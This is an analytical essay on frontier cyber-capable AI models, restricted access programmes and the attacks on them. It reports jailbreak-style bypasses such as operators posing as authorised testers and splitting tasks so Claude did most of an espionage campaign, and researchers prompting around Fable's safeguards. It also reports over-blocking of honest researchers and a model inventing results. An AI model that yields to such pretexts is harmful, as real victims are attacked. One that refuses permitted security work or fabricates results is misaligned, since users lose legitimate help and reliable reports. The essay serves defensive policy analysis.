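Mythos Preview was announced in early April 2026, and a rival model caught up within weeks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recounts tests published by AISI on 30 April, in which another developer's model scored 71.4 percent on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. The other model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* identifies that model as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and notes that the simulated network had no active defences.

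Still, two models can be equally skilled without giving users equal access to those skills. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write the React exploit in OpenAI's example, so an attacker would have had to get around its safeguards first. Open-weight models are a more serious substitute, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can revoke their access.

In July, AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 from February. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the gap on these tasks was four to five months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The gap was wider in simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

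That month AISI also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, together with its American counterpart, CAISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out shortly before the planned release of the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing complete exploits for recent flaws in the V8 browser engine. The best earlier open-weight model scored 24 percent, but Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations.

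If the lag of four to five months had held for every model, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview by about September. That may be too early, because AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen, and a larger jump could take longer to match. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. That range started at the beginning of December 2026.

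Some researchers think the restricted models were never that special. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes an experiment by AISLE, a company with its own AI bug-hunting business. AISLE picked out the code containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos, and gave it to eight models, some of them small. All eight found the memory bug, but searching a whole operating system for an unknown flaw is much harder, as is turning one into a working attack.

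*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* makes a similar but better argument. An AI model's results depend heavily on the software around it, which breaks up the task, runs tools and checks the answers. Good software can make a weaker model much more useful, so restricting the strongest model doesn't firmly limit what an attacker can do. The paper accepts that restrictions delay particular attacks on particular products. It also considers the objection that most attackers lack the expertise to build such software, and concedes that its own system took months of work. Restrictions may therefore still hold back ordinary criminals when they no longer hold back a well-funded team. This benefit will shrink as people publish ready-made attack tools, which Anthropic says some have already done.

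A restriction mainly gives defenders time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, found that early access let defenders remove hidden flaws before attackers used them. It also found that researchers displaced by the model moved on to other code, so some of the benefit reached organisations without access. Whether defenders stay ahead depends on when attackers get comparable models and how good those models are.

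However, a five-month lag between models doesn't mean five months of safety. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the gap in release dates, the time people need to obtain and use a substitute, and the time it takes to turn a model into working protection. It finds that current evidence mainly measures the release gap. The other two could favour attackers, because a hospital has to buy a substitute legally, get approval to use it and test each patch before installing it, while a criminal can download an open model the day it comes out.

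Suppose selected defenders get a model five months before an equivalent reaches attackers. A hospital that needs three months to find and patch its flaws finishes two months early, while one that needs eight is exposed for three months. Restricting the model for another month would protect the slower hospital as much as patching a month faster, but the AI company can provide that month only if no rival releases an equivalent model first.

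## How do attackers exploit provisional access?

Limits on provisional access work only if the gatekeeper is right about who is using an account and what they want. A daily quota depends on one person not having a thousand accounts, and a background check depends on applicants using their own names. Attackers have violated both conditions, and several others. Some waited to be given more access, but most found ways to avoid waiting.

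Much of the evidence about AI comes from Anthropic, which can study its own customers closely but sees little of what they do elsewhere. It also competes with some of the companies it accuses.

### One person, one account

In AI, the largest known multiple-identity attacks, in which one actor holds many accounts, are the campaigns to distil Claude.

Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, using proxy services that resell access to Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the companies' more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned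 an account, a new one replaced it.

In September Anthropic reported further campaigns, two of which were each bigger than the three earlier ones combined:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
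| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. That is a lot for a person typing questions but not for a programming agent, which can send a request for every step of a job. If each account had been limited to 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up that pace, not many more than a single proxy service was already running.

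Moonshot's accounts were even harder to catch with a quota. In the ten-day period, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, and no honest customer would accept a quota that low.

Nobody has reliably estimated how much these campaigns cost. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train three versions of its Qwen models, and closing the accounts can't undo that. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, partly because details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence.

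The relevant limit would have been on the number of accounts per real customer. When Anthropic sees signs of resale, it can now require accounts to verify an identity, and it bans those that fail. It also tries to trace proxy accounts to a particular organisation, so that it can act more comprehensively than by banning them one at a time. Even a large ban may not end a campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

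Fraudsters most often set up their accounts through Anthropic's routes for education, security research and start-ups. These routes exist to let in people without a long record, so it isn't surprising that people with false records used them. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on these routes.

Identity checks don't stop every attacker either. A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic investigated had software that opened accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity checks and stored them for later use.

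### The account holder is the user

An attacker can avoid checks by using the account, key or working environment of someone who has already passed them.

Anthropic describes a group of extortionists that it suspects has links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. During its break-ins, the group also stole API keys for AI models. It used one key for about three weeks, and in that time compromised a French retail chain and probed an online identity company. The key's owner would have appeared responsible for the activity and may have had to pay for it.

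In a separate campaign in spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The attack traffic was harder to notice because it was mixed with the key owners' own traffic.

If the first key had expired after seven days, as Anthropic currently requires of keys in its defensive tier, the thieves would have had one week instead of three, unless they could steal its replacement. A week is still a long time for such attackers. In another break-in, one of them went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, and that rule would probably have helped more.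 The thieves would have had to keep working through the owner's network, where the owner had a better chance of noticing them.

These keys gave access to models that anyone could use, but the Russian-speaking group wanted a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It stole keys from an AI vendor's testing system, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model, and all failed.

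On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, members of a private Discord group with no apparent criminal plans began using the model without permission. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that they guessed the model's online address and that an employee of an Anthropic contractor seems to have helped. They still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

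The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and didn't use the model for attacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its core systems. The known harm was therefore small, but the group could have done serious damage in its two weeks with a model that could write working exploits. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report claiming" unauthorised access, which suggests that the company learned of the problem from the journalists.

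Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, but David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must have got in, but that is a guess.

Tying access to named people on approved devices, and holding contractors to the same rule, would have helped. Anthropic's current tier for offensive work partly does this, with a cap of 75 users and stronger logins. An approved employee could still type in a friend's requests, and only monitoring could catch that.

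### Good conduct predicts good conduct

In the best-documented case of a patient attacker, someone using the name Jia Tan joined the project behind xz Utils, a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reports that Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch in October 2021 and then kept sending useful ones. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, was struggling to keep up with the work.

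Between April and June 2022, other accounts complained on the mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. They were probably fakes created to help Jia Tan, since many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. This resembles a weakness Douceur identified, in which fake members help admit one another.

By the end of December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the code directly. For almost 14 more months they did nothing clearly harmful, although a few of their changes may have been preparation. In February 2024 they added a backdoor that would have let them run any command on an affected computer without logging in. The engineer Andres Freund reported it almost five weeks later. By then it had reached development versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems. The known harm was mainly the work of cleaning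 up. Debian, for example, stopped building new packages while it rebuilt the machines that produce them.

Collin relied on Jia Tan's good work and on what looked like demand from users. Requiring a second reviewer for every change might not have stopped the attack, because much of the malicious code was hidden in test files that people rarely examine. But the part that installed the backdoor was in the packaged release and not in the public source code. If Debian and Fedora had built xz from the public code, they would have left that part out, and Jia Tan would have had to put it where more people could see it. Arch Linux switched to the public code on the day Freund reported the backdoor.

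Lenders have long faced a patient form of attack called bust-out fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Payment Default Scheme* explains that a fraudster opens credit accounts under an invented identity and pays on time for months or years, which leads lenders to raise the credit limits. The fraudster then spends all the available credit, usually within a short time, and never repays it.

In the Federal Reserve's fictional example, most of the limits rise from about $5,000 to $35,000 over four years, or roughly 4 percent a month. By the waiting condition, a fraudster whose good behaviour costs nothing gains by waiting unless a month's delay makes the money worth over 4 percent less to them. Good behaviour costs little here because the fraudster keeps whatever they buy with the card.

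In a real and much larger case, federal prosecutors in 2013 charged 18 people with inventing more than 7,000 identities to obtain over 25,000 credit cards. Confirmed losses exceeded $200 million. *Feds Bust Huge Credit Fraud Ring* (Bobkoff, 2013) reports that the fraud lasted at least six years and that the ring first made payments responsibly to improve the invented people's credit scores. *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey) describes how the ring also used sham companies to send false payment histories to the credit bureaus. By January 2017, the number of defendants had grown to 22, and 19 of them had pleaded guilty (Fortune, 2017).

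The losses averaged about $8,000 a card, so the credit limits kept each loss fairly small. The ring made its money by having many cards. Slower increases in credit would have reduced the profit on each one, but checking that the applicants existed would have mattered more.

Such fraud is common. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) cites an industry estimate that fraud with made-up identities, including bust-outs, cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016, at an average of $15,000 a case, which implies about 400,000 cases that year. According to the paper, lenders define and detect this fraud in different ways, so the total is only a rough guide.

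### The stated identity or purpose is true

A company that hires a remote programmer has to give them some access to its systems before seeing much of their work. North Korea has exploited this by placing workers in American companies under stolen or purchased identities.

In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, along with operations at more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas. In a laptop farm, someone in the United States keeps employers' computers running so that workers overseas appear to be in the country. Officials seized about 187 devices. Prosecutors say that two American helpers enabled a group of North Koreans to earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*), but a court has yet to decide the case. Similar schemes have been running for eight years.

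As well as collecting wages, the IT workers use sensitive data to extort businesses, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026).

Ordinary job probation does little against North Korean workers who take engineering jobs for the salary, because they can earn it by doing the work. Probation used to at least test whether they had the skills they claimed. But Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes workers who held these jobs while apparently unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without AI.

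Meeting new employees in person to hand over their laptops would make the deception much harder. Narrow permissions would reduce the data impostors could steal but wouldn't stop them from collecting wages. The problem also affects AI access programmes, since prosecutors say the victims included cybersecurity companies. Anthropic asks firms that want its offensive tier to run background checks on their staff, but a check on a stolen identity may return the clean record of its real owner.

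Other attackers have lied about their purpose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators got Claude to help by claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, although it sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work.

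Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity went on for so long, and spent the next ten days banning accounts and mapping the operation. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins but hasn't said when the attacks began or how much damage they did.

A criminal whom Anthropic had reported on a few months earlier told a similar lie, giving Claude standing instructions that described the work as authorised security testing. That person may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. These cases help explain why the models that Campbell and colleagues tested were suspicious of students who said they had permission.

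A reviewer who looked at one request at a time would probably have missed the espionage campaign. Monitoring the whole account worked better, but it caught the campaign only after some attacks had succeeded. Requiring proof that each target had given permission would have been a stronger safeguard, because the group couldn't have obtained that proof. Checking only that the operators worked for a security firm would have been weaker, because an intelligence service can set up a real firm.

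Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about biology. It looked at 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served harmful purposes. Anthropic argues that filters can't reliably detect a user's intent from such technical questions, so access to the most advanced biological help should depend on who the user is and where they work. It also says that state-linked users get around its controls in several ways, including by misusing exemptions from data retention.

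### Reporting flaws shows good faith

One member of the extortion group claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two companies the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic reports this only as a claim, and a criminal's word isn't strong evidence, but nothing about how bounties work makes it implausible.

The $7,000 is far less than extortionists demand. Valid reports also help a hacker get into private programmes, though there is no evidence that this attacker got into one. Admission to private programmes is therefore the most important point at which to limit access, and a programme can use HackerOne's optional identity and background checks there.

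Attackers can also learn from bounty programmes without taking part. The same person appeared to collect bug reports from HackerOne to study particular targets. Delaying publication until customers have installed a fix would make old reports less useful to attackers.

### Skill among 832 banned accounts

Many access programmes ask for evidence of skill, such as a certificate or published research. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) offers some evidence on how skill relates to danger. The researchers studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques.

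The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victims would still get a meaningful score. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

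Technical skill is part of the attacker's profile, so the researchers removed it from the score before comparing the two. Skill's correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that differences in skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of different techniques an attacker used had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27.

The tasks attackers gave Claude were more informative. The 54 who used it to move from one computer to another inside a hacked network scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Attackers also became more dangerous by this measure. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

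The weak correlation means that a gatekeeper shouldn't assume unskilled applicants are harmless, or give them more freedom on that basis. AI can supply much of the skill that an attacker lacks.

Credentials may still be useful for vetting. All 832 accounts were malicious, so the study can't show whether honest applicants are more likely than attackers to hold a certificate. If 60 percent of honest applicants and 20 percent of attackers had one, the odds that an applicant with a certificate was malicious would be a third of the odds for applicants overall. The certificate would help even if it were unrelated to how dangerous each attacker was. Nobody has published the real percentages. The researchers also estimated skill from what people did with Claude, and attackers skilled enough to avoid a ban aren't in the data.

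Credentials may help decide who gets in, but they are a poor guide to how much harm a bad applicant could do, which depends more on what the model will help with. Monitoring users is harder in a tier for offensive work. Moving through a network was the clearest sign of a dangerous attacker among the banned accounts, but it is also a routine part of an authorised penetration test. In that tier, the gatekeeper needs to know whether the network's owner agreed to the test.

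### Attacks on probation and ways around it

A longer probation would have affected these attackers very differently:

| Attack | Did it depend on promotion? | Likely effect of a longer probation |
|---|---|---|
| xz Utils | Yes | A longer wait, and perhaps a missed opportunity |
| Bust-out fraud | Yes | Later theft, and less profit if limits also rose more slowly |
| North Korean workers | No, they earned wages from the start | Little, unless it kept sensitive data from them |
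| Bounty-collecting extortionist | Not as far as anyone knows | None on the bounties |
| Distillation | No | A delay for new accounts but not for old ones |
| Stolen keys and Mythos Preview | No | None, since the attackers used other people's access |
| Espionage group | No | A delay at most, if ordinary accounts had a probation |

Only xz Utils and bust-out fraud were clearly attacks on probation itself, in which good conduct earned the access that the attacker later misused. A longer wait might have made a difference in the xz case. If Collin had waited 28 months instead of 14 before letting Jia Tan change the code directly, Jia Tan would have gained that permission at the end of February 2024. On 5 March, the developers of another Linux component merged a change that would apparently have defeated the backdoor. Jia Tan could have looked for another way in, but would have had to start planning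 again. The longer wait would also have left Collin without Jia Tan's help for another 14 months.

The attackers in the known AI cases all bypassed probation, but these cases don't show that patient attackers are rare. Anthropic's restricted tiers are new, so few people have had time to earn trust in them and then betray it. An attacker who is still behaving well also looks like any other good customer. The people who stole keys or ran thousands of accounts were easier to find because they had already begun their attacks.

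A stricter probation can give attackers more reason to steal accounts that are already trusted. If a permissive account takes a year to earn, stealing one lets an attacker skip the wait. A gatekeeper that lengthens probation therefore also needs to protect its trusted users' accounts better, including those of its contractors.

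## Who is wrongly kept out, and what does it cost?

The checks that stop impostors also stop some honest people. Gatekeepers seldom hear about it, because someone they wrongly refuse usually finds another tool or gives up. Most of the evidence comes from people annoyed enough to write about being refused, so it shows how safeguards block honest users but not how often.

### False refusals

In April 2026 Graham Helton, a red team worker, asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the options for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request, Helton (2026) recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Helton applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was approved a few days later, with a warning that the approval didn't cover things like writing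 ransomware. Claude then wrote ransomware for Helton anyway. The check delayed an honest tester and didn't stop one of the most harmful uses, though Anthropic has since replaced that version of the programme.

Other researchers lost whole sessions that month, according to PiunikaWeb. If the safeguards flagged anything earlier in a conversation, they could block even a simple follow-up, and the researcher had to start again. Tim Becker, one of those affected, argued that real attackers run their own models and wouldn't waste an unknown flaw by showing it to Anthropic. Some attackers surely think that way, but Anthropic caught the espionage group and the extortionists using Claude.

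By September, work could continue after a block. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes how Opus 5.5 broke off an answer and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. The classifiers, automated systems that screen for dangerous content, check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can react to something the user never typed. A mistaken block interrupts the user's work and leaves them with the weaker model, which makes little difference for a routine question but more for a hard one.

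OpenAI's customers had similar complaints. In April, Axios reported that earlier GPT models had refused dual-use questions from some of the company's security partners, and that OpenAI designed GPT-5.4-Cyber partly to reduce such refusals.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

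When attackers are rare, even a very accurate classifier mostly blocks honest people, and a wider margin blocks many more of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of a million security requests are malicious. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the rest stops 990 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. If a wider margin raises those rates to 99.9 percent and 15 percent, it stops nine more malicious requests and about 100,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 11,000 legitimate requests blocked for each extra malicious one. That could be justified if it stopped an attack on a hospital network, but not if the attacker could get the same answer from another model.

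### Who fails the checks

There don't seem to be any public figures for how many honest applicants fail vetting, but the rules show who is likely to.

Independent researchers can't get Anthropic's tier for offensive work, however good they are. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports results for Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 cyber tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks without special access, 46 with Defense Access, the highest tier open to individuals, and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Most of the tasks were presumably offensive, so the defensive tier was working as Anthropic intended. But a lone researcher with a legitimate reason to do such work gets hardly more help than the general public.

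Small firms can qualify for access, but a one-person consultancy can't employ the two certified testers that Anthropic asks of firms without accreditation. It could offer a CVE credit instead, if the credit is in the firm's name rather than the owner's.

Open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, but only with a paid plan or a funded API account, which is awkward for unpaid volunteers. In October Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. Maintainers get a list of possible flaws that somebody still has to check, but they don't get access to the models.

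Individuals also need a physical identity document, since Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies. That excludes people who have lost their papers and deters researchers who use a pseudonym for fear of retaliation. Paperwork can also keep out well-established applicants, as happened to the university team that asked for TikTok's election data.

Foreigners can be refused access without anyone looking at their record. Synack has limited some public sector work to citizens of five countries, and in June 2026 the US government went much further.

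### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

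On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and gave no detailed explanation of the security concern.

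Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Americans'. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, a German analyst at an American bank would have lost access while an American colleague kept it.

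Two days later, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift the order. The signatories included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, and Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos. According to Poireault (2026) in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, they argued that spotting insecure code is a basic function of any coding assistant and that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. They thought taking the best tools from defenders without good reason was dangerous, and wanted an open, scientific process for assessing such risks.

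Anthropic's own tests supported them. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it tested.

The government had some reason to worry, because a broad bypass of Fable's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. But the bypass it knew about was narrow, and nationality was a strange basis for the order, since a bypass works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

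The government restored access in stages. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners". These were US organisations on a government-approved list. The same day, OpenAI said it would first release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved, at the administration's request.

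The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which says Anthropic no longer needed a licence even for a "deemed export", which means sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after 18 days according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

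Honest users were still affected after that, because Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If weaker models could do everything the technique made possible, as Anthropic says, the classifier added very little security in return for this extra friction.

### What Glasswing found

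By 22 May, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In its update that day, Anthropic didn't say how many of these had been independently checked or patched. The October survey put the partners' total at 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, with another 5,500 from Anthropic's scans of open-source code. More than 33,000 of the combined total have been rated high or critical so far.

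Anthropic publishes much more about the open-source scans than about the partners' separate work. By May, outside firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged that 1,587 were real and confirmed that 1,094 were high or critical. The model was usually right that there was a flaw, but it overrated more than a third of these findings. If the partners' count of 10,000 used the model's own ratings, the true figure might be nearer 6,000, but no such discount applies if the partners had already checked them.

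Openwall (2026) preserves the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the current ones:

| Open-source scans, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the vulnerability research company VulnCheck, gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. That number comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which seems to lag behind the dashboard. VulnCheck noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patches, so by that measure maintainers had fixed about 200 more by November. Comparing 217 with all 37,966 findings is also a bit unfair, because maintainers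 can't patch flaws that Anthropic hasn't reported to them. Still, 12 percent is a poor result for a project meant to make software safer.

The main shortage is of people to review findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Anthropic's dashboard shows a much higher accuracy rate of 94 percent, but this covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts real bugs that a maintainer may see no reason to fix.

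#### Would other tools have found the same flaws?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) says it is untrue that Mythos finds more flaws than other models, and complains that Anthropic won't release the details. The complaint is fair, but without those details Schneier's own claim is also hard to prove.

Some of the flaws would certainly have been found anyway. VulnCheck found 18 that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, and by November, 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were marked as duplicates. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that others are finding the same flaws, though some may be flaws that Claude found twice.

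The best evidence on the other side comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though some of the increase may have come from Mozilla searching harder the second time. A proper comparison would give several models the same code, supporting software and budget, then count the confirmed flaws that only one of them found. Mythos Preview probably found many flaws sooner than public models would have, but nobody will know how many until someone publishes such a comparison.

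### What exclusion costs defenders

The harm depends heavily on whether the people left out could have fixed what they found. If Mozilla had been limited to the older model, and it had again found about 27 flaws, some 240 others would have stayed in Firefox until a better tool became available. A volunteer project with a long queue of reports loses much less from being left out. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down.

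A rough estimate of the harm from excluding one organisation is the number of extra flaws it would find with the restricted model, multiplied by the share it would fix. If a software firm could find 100 serious flaws with the restricted model and 40 with public ones, and would fix half of those it found, excluding it leaves 30 more flaws open. If 1,000 such firms wait five months for an equivalent model, 30,000 more flaws stay open for those five months.

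Attackers would use only a small fraction of the 30,000 flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. At that rate, about 135 of the 30,000 would lead to attacks. I wouldn't put much weight on this number, because the inputs for the firms are invented and flaws that stay open may be more attractive to attackers than published ones. But it suggests that exclusion does real harm, though far less than the raw counts of flaws imply.

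Excluded organisations also got some indirect help. Large American banks passed findings on to smaller banks that had no access, according to Tolomia. At first Anthropic required partners to keep findings within the programme, but by June it let them share with regulators, maintainers and others. Public models also helped, with businesses using Opus 4.7 through Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This patching was faster than the open-source work, largely because the businesses were fixing their own code.

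### Broad or narrow access?

In April OpenAI planned to verify thousands of people, while Anthropic admitted a few dozen organisations. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, called security "a team sport" and told reporters that nobody should be picking winners and losers. On this view, the danger depends on who uses the model, so a company should check identities, monitor use and otherwise let defenders in.

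Anthropic thought nobody's safeguards were good enough for that yet. Rivals were likely to build similar models soon, so it wanted the organisations whose code everyone depends on to get a head start, because fixing flaws in that code also protects their users.

The two positions were closer than they look from the numbers, because OpenAI also limited its most permissive model to a smaller vetted group at first. Glasswing's results partly support each side. Checking and patching were the bottleneck, so thousands more people searching open-source code in April would mostly have lengthened the maintainers' queues. But a company that searches its own code doesn't add to anyone else's queue, and most such companies were left out. The case for broad access is much stronger for people who can fix what they find than for people who can only report it.

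The programmes have since become more alike. Anthropic admits verified individuals for defensive work, and OpenAI keeps its most permissive tier almost entirely for approved businesses. Neither programme provides well for independent researchers who do legitimate offensive security work.

### The privacy cost

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring and get models without the usual filters. They also hand over identity documents and sometimes a selfie. Anyone who steals these can impersonate the researcher, who can't change their face as they would a password.

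The logs may be worth even more, because a security team's prompts can contain source code, clients' names and unpatched flaws. A criminal who stole an archive of them could learn how to get into many companies at once. Logs can also reveal which company a researcher is investigating before the researcher is ready to publish, and a court could order the AI company to hand them over. Good security at the AI company may not be enough, since the people who accessed Mythos Preview without permission seem to have had help from a contractor's employee.

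The argument for keeping customers' data is that a company can't revoke access for misuse it can't see. The espionage group split its attack into small tasks, and a system that deleted each request immediately could hardly have connected them. Anthropic gave a similar reason in June for keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, saying that this helps it study and fix ways around the safeguards. It admitted that the policy had real drawbacks with customers. The argument seems right to me, but it supports a short retention period better than a long one. If the company really deletes the data after 30 days, someone who copies the archive once gets a month of prompts instead of several years' worth.

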